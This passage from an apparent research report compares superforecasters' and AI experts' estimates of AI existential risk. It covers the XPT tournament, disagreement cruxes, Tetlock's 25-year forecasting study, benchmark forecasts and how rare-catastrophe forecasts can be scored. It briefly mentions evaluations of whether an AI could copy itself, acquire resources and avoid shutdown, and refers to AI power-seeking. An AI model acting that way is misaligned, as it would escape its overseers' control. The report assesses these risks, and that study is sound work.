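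The groups also disagreed about a less extreme disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. The sceptics therefore doubted much more than whether AI could kill the last few survivors.

### What would change their minds

The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants and researchers suggested about 250. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in more depth, estimating how likely a "yes" was and how a "yes" would change their forecast of existential catastrophe.

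One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

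Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to this question to shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This doesn't mean the participants were stubborn. If someone's estimates are consistent, her present estimate is the average of those she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. So a sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

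A concerned participant's estimate can change more. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate from 25% to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly that informative, but the most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A war between major powers would also have changed its members' estimates a great deal, perhaps because they thought governments would then rush to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy, although they often come up in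 arguments about the danger.

Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind by someone whose judgment they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Another possible reason is that people adjust their beliefs to fit in, which would make agreement within a group weaker evidence.

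Unlike the two sides in the dispute over a Soviet first strike, the participants in this project identified the steps on which they disagreed and said how much particular evidence would matter. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and the institute says how much the results should affect anyone's estimate for 2100 is still an open question.

### A disagreement about timing

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance. But the groups disagreed about when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

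The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics see the risk as spread over the whole period, while the concerned group sees it as concentrated before 2100.

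This fits the XPT, where the gap also narrowed with time. But the new question changed both the deadline and the list of disasters, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from each. A sceptic who thinks extinction very unlikely might still give 30% because of the chance of widespread unhappiness by the year 2800.

If the two groups differ mainly on timing, a government that believed the sceptics might think it had centuries to learn how to control AI, while one that believed the concerned group might think it had a couple of decades. Many of the sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring, and one said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

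### Who took part

A common explanation for the experts' higher estimates is that people already frightened of AI go to work on AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their average was 16.2% and their median was 5%. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference, but the wording and answer formats also differed, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

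Self-selection could easily explain why the concerned group in the follow-up started at 25%, since the organisers had looked for people who were worried. It explains the XPT result less well. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3%, slightly less than the 5% from the much larger survey of AI researchers. The survey figure should be higher, because its question also covered loss of power and set no deadline, but the comparison provides no evidence that the XPT had recruited unusually alarmed experts. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers. That would affect both groups, so these figures can't test it.

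Forecasters with good records don't all agree either. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records on short-range questions. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes a large gap between the forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and those of Samotsvety, a prize-winning team Alexander has cited. The reader guesses that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and knew more about the technology, but warns that the two sets of forecasts are hard to compare directly.

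### What the superforecasters knew

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the XPT, thought many of the others dismissed recent progress as hype. His main success in changing minds was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality but became less sure after McCluskey pointed him to work on the subject. McCluskey also complained that the organisers had spread people's attention over too many questions. Alexander, who quotes his account, was reluctant to defer to the sceptics because he found their arguments so weak.

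But McCluskey was hardly more impressed by the experts. He thought he knew as much about the risk from AI as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, though, and Rosenberg and colleagues say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. Even so, the people classed as experts differed greatly in what they knew.

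*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether learning about the arguments made people worry or people who were already worried were more likely to read about them.

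The follow-up is a better test because sceptics were given the arguments and then asked for their estimates again. After a median of 80 hours, their median estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. Both groups could summarise the other side's case fairly well. The sceptics, for example, recognised that alignment might be very hard and that competition might make companies careless. Karger doubts that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and says there is no evidence that it would.

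The test is incomplete, however. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries omitted the concerned group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have understood most of the individual arguments without grasping why their opponents treated survival as the outcome that needed explaining.

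The XPT's date does not explain much either. It ended before the release of ChatGPT, and Alexander notes that over the following year the Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. He thought the XPT superforecasters' estimate might likewise rise from about 2% to 5%. The sceptics in the follow-up had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and still barely changed their estimates, although they were a small group picked by the organisers for their low estimates.

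### Precedent and theory

Differences in how the groups reasoned seem to explain more of the gap. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Neither group could show that the other had picked the wrong reference class.

Alexander observes that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the XPT when they had good data, as on global warming. On natural pandemics, which have centuries of records, the experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he considers both figures reasonable. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of how AI would perform on several standard tests by 2030. If the superforecasters had simply been ignorant about AI, one would expect those forecasts to differ too.

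The sceptics argued that extinction requires a long series of unlikely events, and the concerned group argued the same about survival. If five independent events each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 3%. The sceptics would read that as the chance of extinction, and the concerned group would read it as the chance of survival. Multiplying probabilities can't show which group is right, because they disagree about what happens if nothing special intervenes. The events also may not be independent, as titotal's example of the Trump nomination showed.

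The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the institute's summary suggests that this may come from the group's position in the debate. Anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, because they can't simply point to the record as their opponents can. Michaels demanded such a theory from anyone who predicted a Soviet attack after decades of restraint.

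A third reader replies that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against an argument. The reader adds that the concerned group has more to lose by changing its mind, because people in AI safety can see themselves as some of the most important people in history. This gives the concerned group a fair reason to doubt itself, but it doesn't show that the sceptics judged the argument well. They might have rejected a sound argument about AI because similar arguments had failed elsewhere. It would help to know whether the concerned group also relies on long, complicated arguments about other subjects, and whether people who do so forecast worse.

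Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the XPT results. He then lowered it to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's median, and joked that in refusing to go further he was following the example of the participants, who had not deferred to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the questions that have already resolved don't offer a more satisfying way to choose between the groups.

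## Does short-range accuracy tell us whom to believe about the long range?

Choosing between superforecasters and AI experts by their track records means assuming that people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. Most of the evidence for forecasting skill covers much shorter periods. The Good Judgment Project measured its superforecasters' lead over ordinary participants on forecasts looking little more than a year ahead, while the forecasts of extinction run to 2100.

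### Expert Political Judgment

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on the specialists he had been questioning since the 1980s. Most of their forecasts resolved within one, three or five years. Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. When they forecast changes of leader, shifts in policy and the state of the economy, they also struggled to beat a simple rule that assumes events will keep happening as often as before. Both groups were less accurate about more distant events, although how fast their accuracy fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

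The book has a reputation for showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject this reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Random guessing is much easier to beat than a simple rule. Always predicting that a leader will still be in office next year, for example, is usually right, so an expert can do worse than that rule and still know a great deal. The book also had no data on forecasts beyond three or five years, so it did not show that they are worthless.

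Tetlock had asked some of his specialists for longer-range forecasts, but only as a sideline, because few people expected anyone to show skill at forecasting 25 years ahead. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers.

### Forecasts scored after twenty-five years

A fair test of long-range skill needs questions that are difficult but possible to answer. Nobody in 1997 could have named the American president of 2022, and predicting that Iceland would not build a nuclear bomb was too easy to show skill. Tetlock and colleagues asked about which countries have openly declared and tested nuclear weapons and where national borders run, both of which change slowly. Forecasters gave the probability of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years for every country or dispute on a list.

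Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988. Four counted as specialists because they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 34 people answered questions about both nuclear weapons and borders. Eleven said they had written about nuclear weapons or proliferation, and nine said they had written about borders, secession or civil war. Each nuclear list had 21 entries. By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those on Sudan and the Russia-Ukraine border.

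| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Size of the difference (Cohen's d) | 0.40 | 0.08, not statistically significant |
| Rise in the Brier score for each further year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Cohen's d is the average gap between the two groups' scores on a question, divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The proliferation specialists had a moderate advantage over other well-educated forecasters, and the border specialists had none. Forecasts about borders also lost accuracy two and a half times as fast as forecasts about proliferation.

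The proliferation specialists also beat the simple rules, scoring about 0.05 on the 25-year questions. Someone who said in each year that no country on the list would ever change its status would have scored about 0.12. Someone who knew in advance that 12% of the questions would end in a "yes", and gave 12% every time, would have scored about 0.10.

Tetlock and colleagues suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied, because their importance depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect something similar of people who work on AI. Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. This doesn't rule out exaggeration by AI researchers, who have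 different reasons for it, but it shows that people who specialize in a danger can be less alarmist about it than others.

One explanation for why knowledge helped on bombs and not on borders is that engineers understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a border move. The specialists also knew which questions to ask. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were close to declaring, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested the following year, and North Korea tested nine years later. Forecasts of how capable AI will become may resemble the nuclear questions. But nobody has established comparable principles for when people lose control of a system more capable than themselves, so forecasts about that seem more like the border questions.

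Tetlock and colleagues list their study's faults at length, including small samples and a crude measure of expertise. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero when the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. On this scale, the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the XPT would both have had to answer zero for extinction from AI, which would have hidden their eightfold disagreement.

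The evidence is also thinner than it looks. The figure of 0.40 comes from 126 comparisons, but these were 42 entries with three deadlines each, and only ten of the comparisons had a "yes". Pakistan's tests accounted for five of the ten, two from forecasts made in 1988 and three from forecasts made in 1997, so anyone who was right about Pakistan got credit several times. Tetlock and colleagues did check whether the specialists would still have had an advantage if events had turned out differently. When they scored the forecasts as though Iran had also acquired the bomb, the advantage rose slightly, to 0.43. When they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as well, it fell to 0.36.

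They also extrapolated the loss of accuracy and estimated that proliferation specialists would still beat a coin toss after a century, while forecasters of border changes would do no better than a coin toss after about fifty years. But a coin toss is easy to beat on rare events, because someone who assigns every event a probability of zero does better as long as fewer than a quarter of the events happen.

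People who doubt that anyone can forecast so far ahead can reply that the researchers picked easy questions and a calm period of history, and Tetlock and colleagues concede this. They think the two sides could argue about such results indefinitely because neither has said what would change its mind, so they suggest that both state what they expect before the next study. A sceptic might expect specialists to have an advantage of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an optimist might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A result of 0.4 would be four standard deviations from the sceptic's expectation and about 1.3 from the optimist's.

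### The estimates of nuclear war

The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat, against a military or civilian target and not as a warning shot. Their average answers were:

| | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

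One can check such answers for consistency without waiting for 2097. If the risk is 5% in every decade, the chance of getting through a century without nuclear war is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 60%. That leaves a 40% chance of war, which is what the specialists said. If the risk is 13% in every decade, the chance of war within a century is 75%, but the others said 42%. They may have thought that the danger would fall steeply after the first decade. It is more likely that they underestimated how fast a small risk adds up, as people commonly do. (Group averages need not fit the formula exactly even when every member is consistent.)

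Tetlock and colleagues see a link between this kind of consistency and accuracy. If that link held up, it would offer a way to judge forecasters before the outcome is known. Their evidence is mixed. The proliferation specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula, but in a regression covering both proliferation and borders, expertise made no significant difference to consistency.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities than the others, scored better, 0.01 against 0.06. These scores are little evidence about their judgment, because anyone who had written zero would have had a perfect score, and if someone had used a weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

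Trusting the specialists completely would make little difference over the long range, because the two groups' estimates for 2097 are only two percentage points apart. Forecasters' estimates did vary with their general view of deterrence. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and expecting nuclear war within a century was −0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation between expecting nuclear weapons to spread and expecting nuclear war within a century was only 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance. People's forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons, where they could show skill, were therefore almost unrelated to whether they expected nuclear war.

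### The first results of the XPT

The XPT allowed a larger comparison of the same kind. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and short-range questions that can stand in for long-range ones are hard to find. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. The total of 172 presumably counts each deadline as a separate question. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

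Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the third percentile of the tournament.

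*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few studies that compare generalist forecasters with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The paper also attributes part of the Good Judgment Project's reported lead over intelligence analysts to a better way of combining forecasts.

Individuals in the XPT did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that kept to their trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule always gives extinction a probability of zero, which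 will look correct until an extinction happens, so the rule's success on other questions is no reason to use it for extinction.

On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. These are the average probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
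| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

An observer who started out trusting both groups equally could use these results as Christiano and Yudkowsky used theirs. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplied together, these give odds of about 65 to one in favour of the experts. But the four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. If they are really one surprise counted four times, the odds should be closer to three to one.

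Unlike AI, climate technology advanced more slowly than the superforecasters and experts expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may reflect knowledge of the subject, or a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case.

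Other evidence makes it more plausible that knowledge of the field improves forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The review treats extending such track records to questions decades away as a problem that is still open.

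### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, no position on the long-term risks was consistently associated with accuracy.

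The result supports neither side's argument about the danger from AI. People who think the danger is exaggerated often point to the superforecasters' low estimates and proven skill, while those who worry about it could now point to the superforecasters' poor showing on AI benchmarks.

Short-range skill may still be related to good judgment about extinction. With 169 participants and no true relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 nineteen times out of twenty. A result near zero therefore rules out a strong relationship only if the scores measure skill well, and a score on a few dozen questions contains a lot of luck. If lasting differences in skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear in the data as 0.15 (0.3 times the square root of a quarter), which researchers could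 hardly distinguish from zero.

Luck is harder to average out when questions are related. If forecasters' luck on any two questions has a correlation of r, then 38 questions average out luck only as well as 38 / (1 + 37r) independent ones, which is about eight when r is just 0.1. The true value of r for the XPT's questions is unknown, but everyone who expected language models to stall did badly on several questions at once.

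The tournament also admitted only people who were already good forecasters or knowledgeable specialists. Accuracy may predict little within a group selected for it, just as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players, who are all tall. Two relationships may also have cancelled each other out. If people who expect rapid technological change are also more worried about AI, they would have forecast the benchmarks more accurately and hydrogen less accurately, and their overall scores would show no connection with their fears.

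The null result is therefore much more useful for refuting claims than for establishing them. Anyone who says the best forecasters have shown extinction to be unlikely needs a correlation between short-range accuracy and lower estimates of extinction risk, and the XPT did not find one. We don't yet know whether a better test would find one.

Much larger sets of questions exist, but they don't include the right kind. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with forecast periods ranging from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts that are well calibrated on average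 may therefore be poorly calibrated on the subject a government cares about most.

AI forecasting systems might eventually shorten the wait for evidence about long-range accuracy. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date and see how well it predicts what followed, which nobody can do with a person, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out. In principle, they could test 25-year forecasts in an afternoon, as long as the system's training had taught it nothing about those years. Keeping a modern language model ignorant of the recent past would be difficult, and there would still be no past human extinctions to test it on.

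### The panel on AI

In 2025 the institute began asking the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, about AI every month. The institute also asks members of the public many of the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

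Some of the forecasts for 2026 are already proving too low. In late 2025 the panel estimated the best score any AI would achieve in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the question for 2026 will resolve at that figure or higher, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges.

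The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter on the post points out that the set had only 15, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, an AI would be able to complete with 80% success, as measured by METR. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This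 exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Neither example measures the panel's overall accuracy, because the institute selected both for how fast progress had been.

Panellists have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will have affected society by 2040, where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9, the superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for an AI that can complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success is 2028, and the experts' is 2030. If the two groups in the XPT disagreed about extinction only because they disagreed about timing, superforecasters who have caught up on timing should now be about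 as worried as experts. Asking both groups about extinction again would test this.

Company leaders' forecasts were the most accurate in the most recent comparison. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

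This counts against the sceptics' forecasts of AI progress, but the leaders' success has the same weakness as the specialists' good scores on nuclear war. People who habitually predict rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid, just as people who give low odds of war will look accurate in peacetime. We can't tell whether the leaders would predict a slowdown unless one happens. They also sell the technology, which gives them a reason to predict rapid progress whether or not they expect it.

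More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute will then check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the other forecasters in their views on extinction. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he has, an observer who trusted both groups equally beforehand should favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, the result will barely help the observer choose between them, just as the Olympiad bet would have settled little if no AI had won gold.

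## Can a forecast of a one-time catastrophe be scored?

Observers learn almost nothing about which forecaster was better unless the unlikely event happens, and human extinction is the extreme case. If AI killed everyone, the outcome would strongly favour whoever had given it the higher probability, but nobody would be alive to notice. If people survive, a forecaster who said 0.38% and one who said 3% will get nearly the same score, and only in 2100.

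Some of these obstacles affect more forecasts than others. Only extinction would leave no one to score the forecast. After a nuclear war, someone could probably still look up what RAND's panel had said. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence about any small risk, including the risk of a disaster that most people would survive. The long wait affects every forecast for 2100, even one about the world's population. A method that shortens the wait may therefore do nothing about the other two problems.

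### Nobody left to keep score

Forecasters normally get the best expected score by stating what they believe, but not when the question is whether humanity will go extinct. Someone who believes an event has probability p, and states q, expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The first term covers the case where the event happens, but nobody could score a forecast after an extinction, so only (1 − p)q² remains. This is smallest when q is zero, whatever the value of p. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 20% chance, and who cares only about her score, should therefore say 0%.

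The logarithmic score has the same flaw, because nobody could impose its penalty after extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the score pushes estimates of extinction upwards, since its penalty for dismissing a risk that comes true is unlimited. But a forecaster who thinks ahead would expect no penalty for answering zero. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT did not all answer zero, so something other than an eventual score must have motivated them, such as honesty, reputation or the prizes that the organisers could pay at once.

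Survivorship also makes it harder to learn from the past. Imagine a hundred planets that each run a 3% risk of extinction in a century, and another hundred that each run a 0.38% risk. An astronomer watching from outside could tell the two groups apart by counting the dead planets. But the inhabitants of every surviving planet see the same record of no extinction. On one view, their survival is no evidence about the risk, because they could not have observed anything else. On another, it is evidence, because survival was slightly less likely on the riskier planets. For risks this small the dispute hardly matters, since survival is very weak evidence even on the second view.

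### What survival is worth

An observer can weigh survival to 2100 in the same way as the result of the Olympiad bet. The XPT's median superforecaster put the probability of survival at 99.62% and its median AI expert put it at 97%, a ratio of about 1.03. Someone who trusted the two equally in 2022 and lived to see 2100 should then put 50.7% of their trust in the superforecaster and 49.3% in the expert.

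The same calculation applies to RAND's 1964 report, in which a panel's median probability of a major war within twenty-five years was 25%. Suppose a rival forecaster had said 2.5%. Twenty-five years without such a war favour the rival by 0.975 to 0.75, or 1.3 to 1, while a war would have favoured the panel by 10 to 1.

| Higher and lower estimate | Evidence for the higher estimate if the event happens | Evidence for the lower estimate if it does not | Independent non-events in a row needed for 20 to 1 |
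|---|---|---|---|
| Major war within 25 years: 25% and 2.5% | 10 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | about 11 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100: 3% and 0.38% | 7.9 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | about 112 |
| One in a million and one in a billion | 1,000 to 1 | 1.000001 to 1 | about 3 million |

The last column shows how many independent cases it would take for the combined evidence to reach 20 to 1. For human extinction the number is 112, since 1.027 multiplied by itself 112 times is about 20, and nobody can arrange that many independent cases. For war, eleven periods of twenty-five years would take almost three centuries, and they would count as independent only if the causes of war in each period were unrelated to those in the others.

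The lowest row matters because sceptical estimates can go as low as the sceptic likes. titotal contrasts them with a guess at the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know the figure can still be sure that it lies between about ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong the guess can be. A probability of extinction has no such lower limit. A sceptic who says one in a billion when one in a million is right understates the risk a thousandfold, and probably nobody will ever detect the mistake.

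### How many questions expose an exaggerator

One way round this is to judge forecasters on many different rare events instead of waiting for one event to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this would also fail, because no scoring rule adequately penalises forecasters who exaggerate rare risks.

One thought experiment compares two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The first forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion to have the same chance of the better Brier score.

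The numbers are so large because the cautious forecaster goes wrong on only one question in a hundred, and loses very little when she does. Call her floor ε, here 0.01. Her average loss per question is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and to ε³ under the Brier score. Luck, meanwhile, makes each forecaster's score on a single question vary by far more than that, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. For the luck to average out, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶, which gives their hundred million and their trillion. (They leave out the constants. Restoring them gives about two billion and two trillion.)

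However, Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may draw an easier set. In a tournament, everybody answers the same questions. The exact and the cautious forecaster then give identical answers to 99% of them, so luck on those questions does not affect the difference between their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, so the calculation below is original to this report.

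Under the Brier score, the cautious forecaster's average extra penalty on a question whose true probability p is below ε is (ε − p)², by the same formula that gave the penalty for rounding. Integrating over p from 0 to ε gives an average loss of ε³/3 per question asked.

The remaining luck comes almost entirely from tail events that happen. When one does, the cautious forecaster beats the exact one by about 2(ε − p), because she gave it more probability. Such an event happens with probability p, so the variance of the difference between their scores is the integral of 4p(ε − p)², which is ε⁴/3.

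After N questions, the exact forecaster's expected total lead is N × ε³/3, with a standard deviation of √(N × ε⁴/3). He has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for N gives 3 × 1.645² / ε², or about 8.1/ε² questions.

For the logarithmic score, the average loss on a tail question is about ε − p − p ln(ε/p), and the cautious forecaster gains ln(ε/p) when the event happens. The same steps give 4 × 1.645² / ε², or about 10.8/ε².

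| When both answer the same questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster's average loss per question | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of the difference in scores per question | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed | 10.8/ε² | 8.1/ε² |
| Questions needed when ε = 1% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Of these, tail events (true probability below 1%) | about 1,080 | about 810 |

So about 100,000 questions would be enough, though 99% of them contribute nothing. An organiser who asked only about tail events would need roughly 1,000 questions. About five of those events would happen, while the cautious forecaster's answers would imply ten. With so few events, the bell curve behind the 1.645 is only a rough guide, and correcting for this raises the required number of questions by about a quarter.

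Worse exaggeration is easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million. If 300 such events are forecast, almost certainly none will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely if each event's chance is one in a million as it is if the chance is 1%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal a gross exaggerator, and about a thousand could reveal a mild one, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling systematic overestimation of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable".

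Such a contest would still be hard to run. The Good Judgment Project asked some five hundred questions in four years, and few of them were about events with less than a 1% chance. The events would also have to be independent. A thousand questions about bank failures might amount to one question about a financial crisis, because banks can fail together. The winner would have shown skill at judging the small chances of bank failures, dam collapses and coups. The calculation does not show whether that skill carries over to extinction, which is the reference class problem again.

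### Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its distant questions to avoid the long wait for outcomes. In this method, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), organisers divide people with strong track records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can pay the prizes within weeks, even if nobody ever learns the answer to the question.

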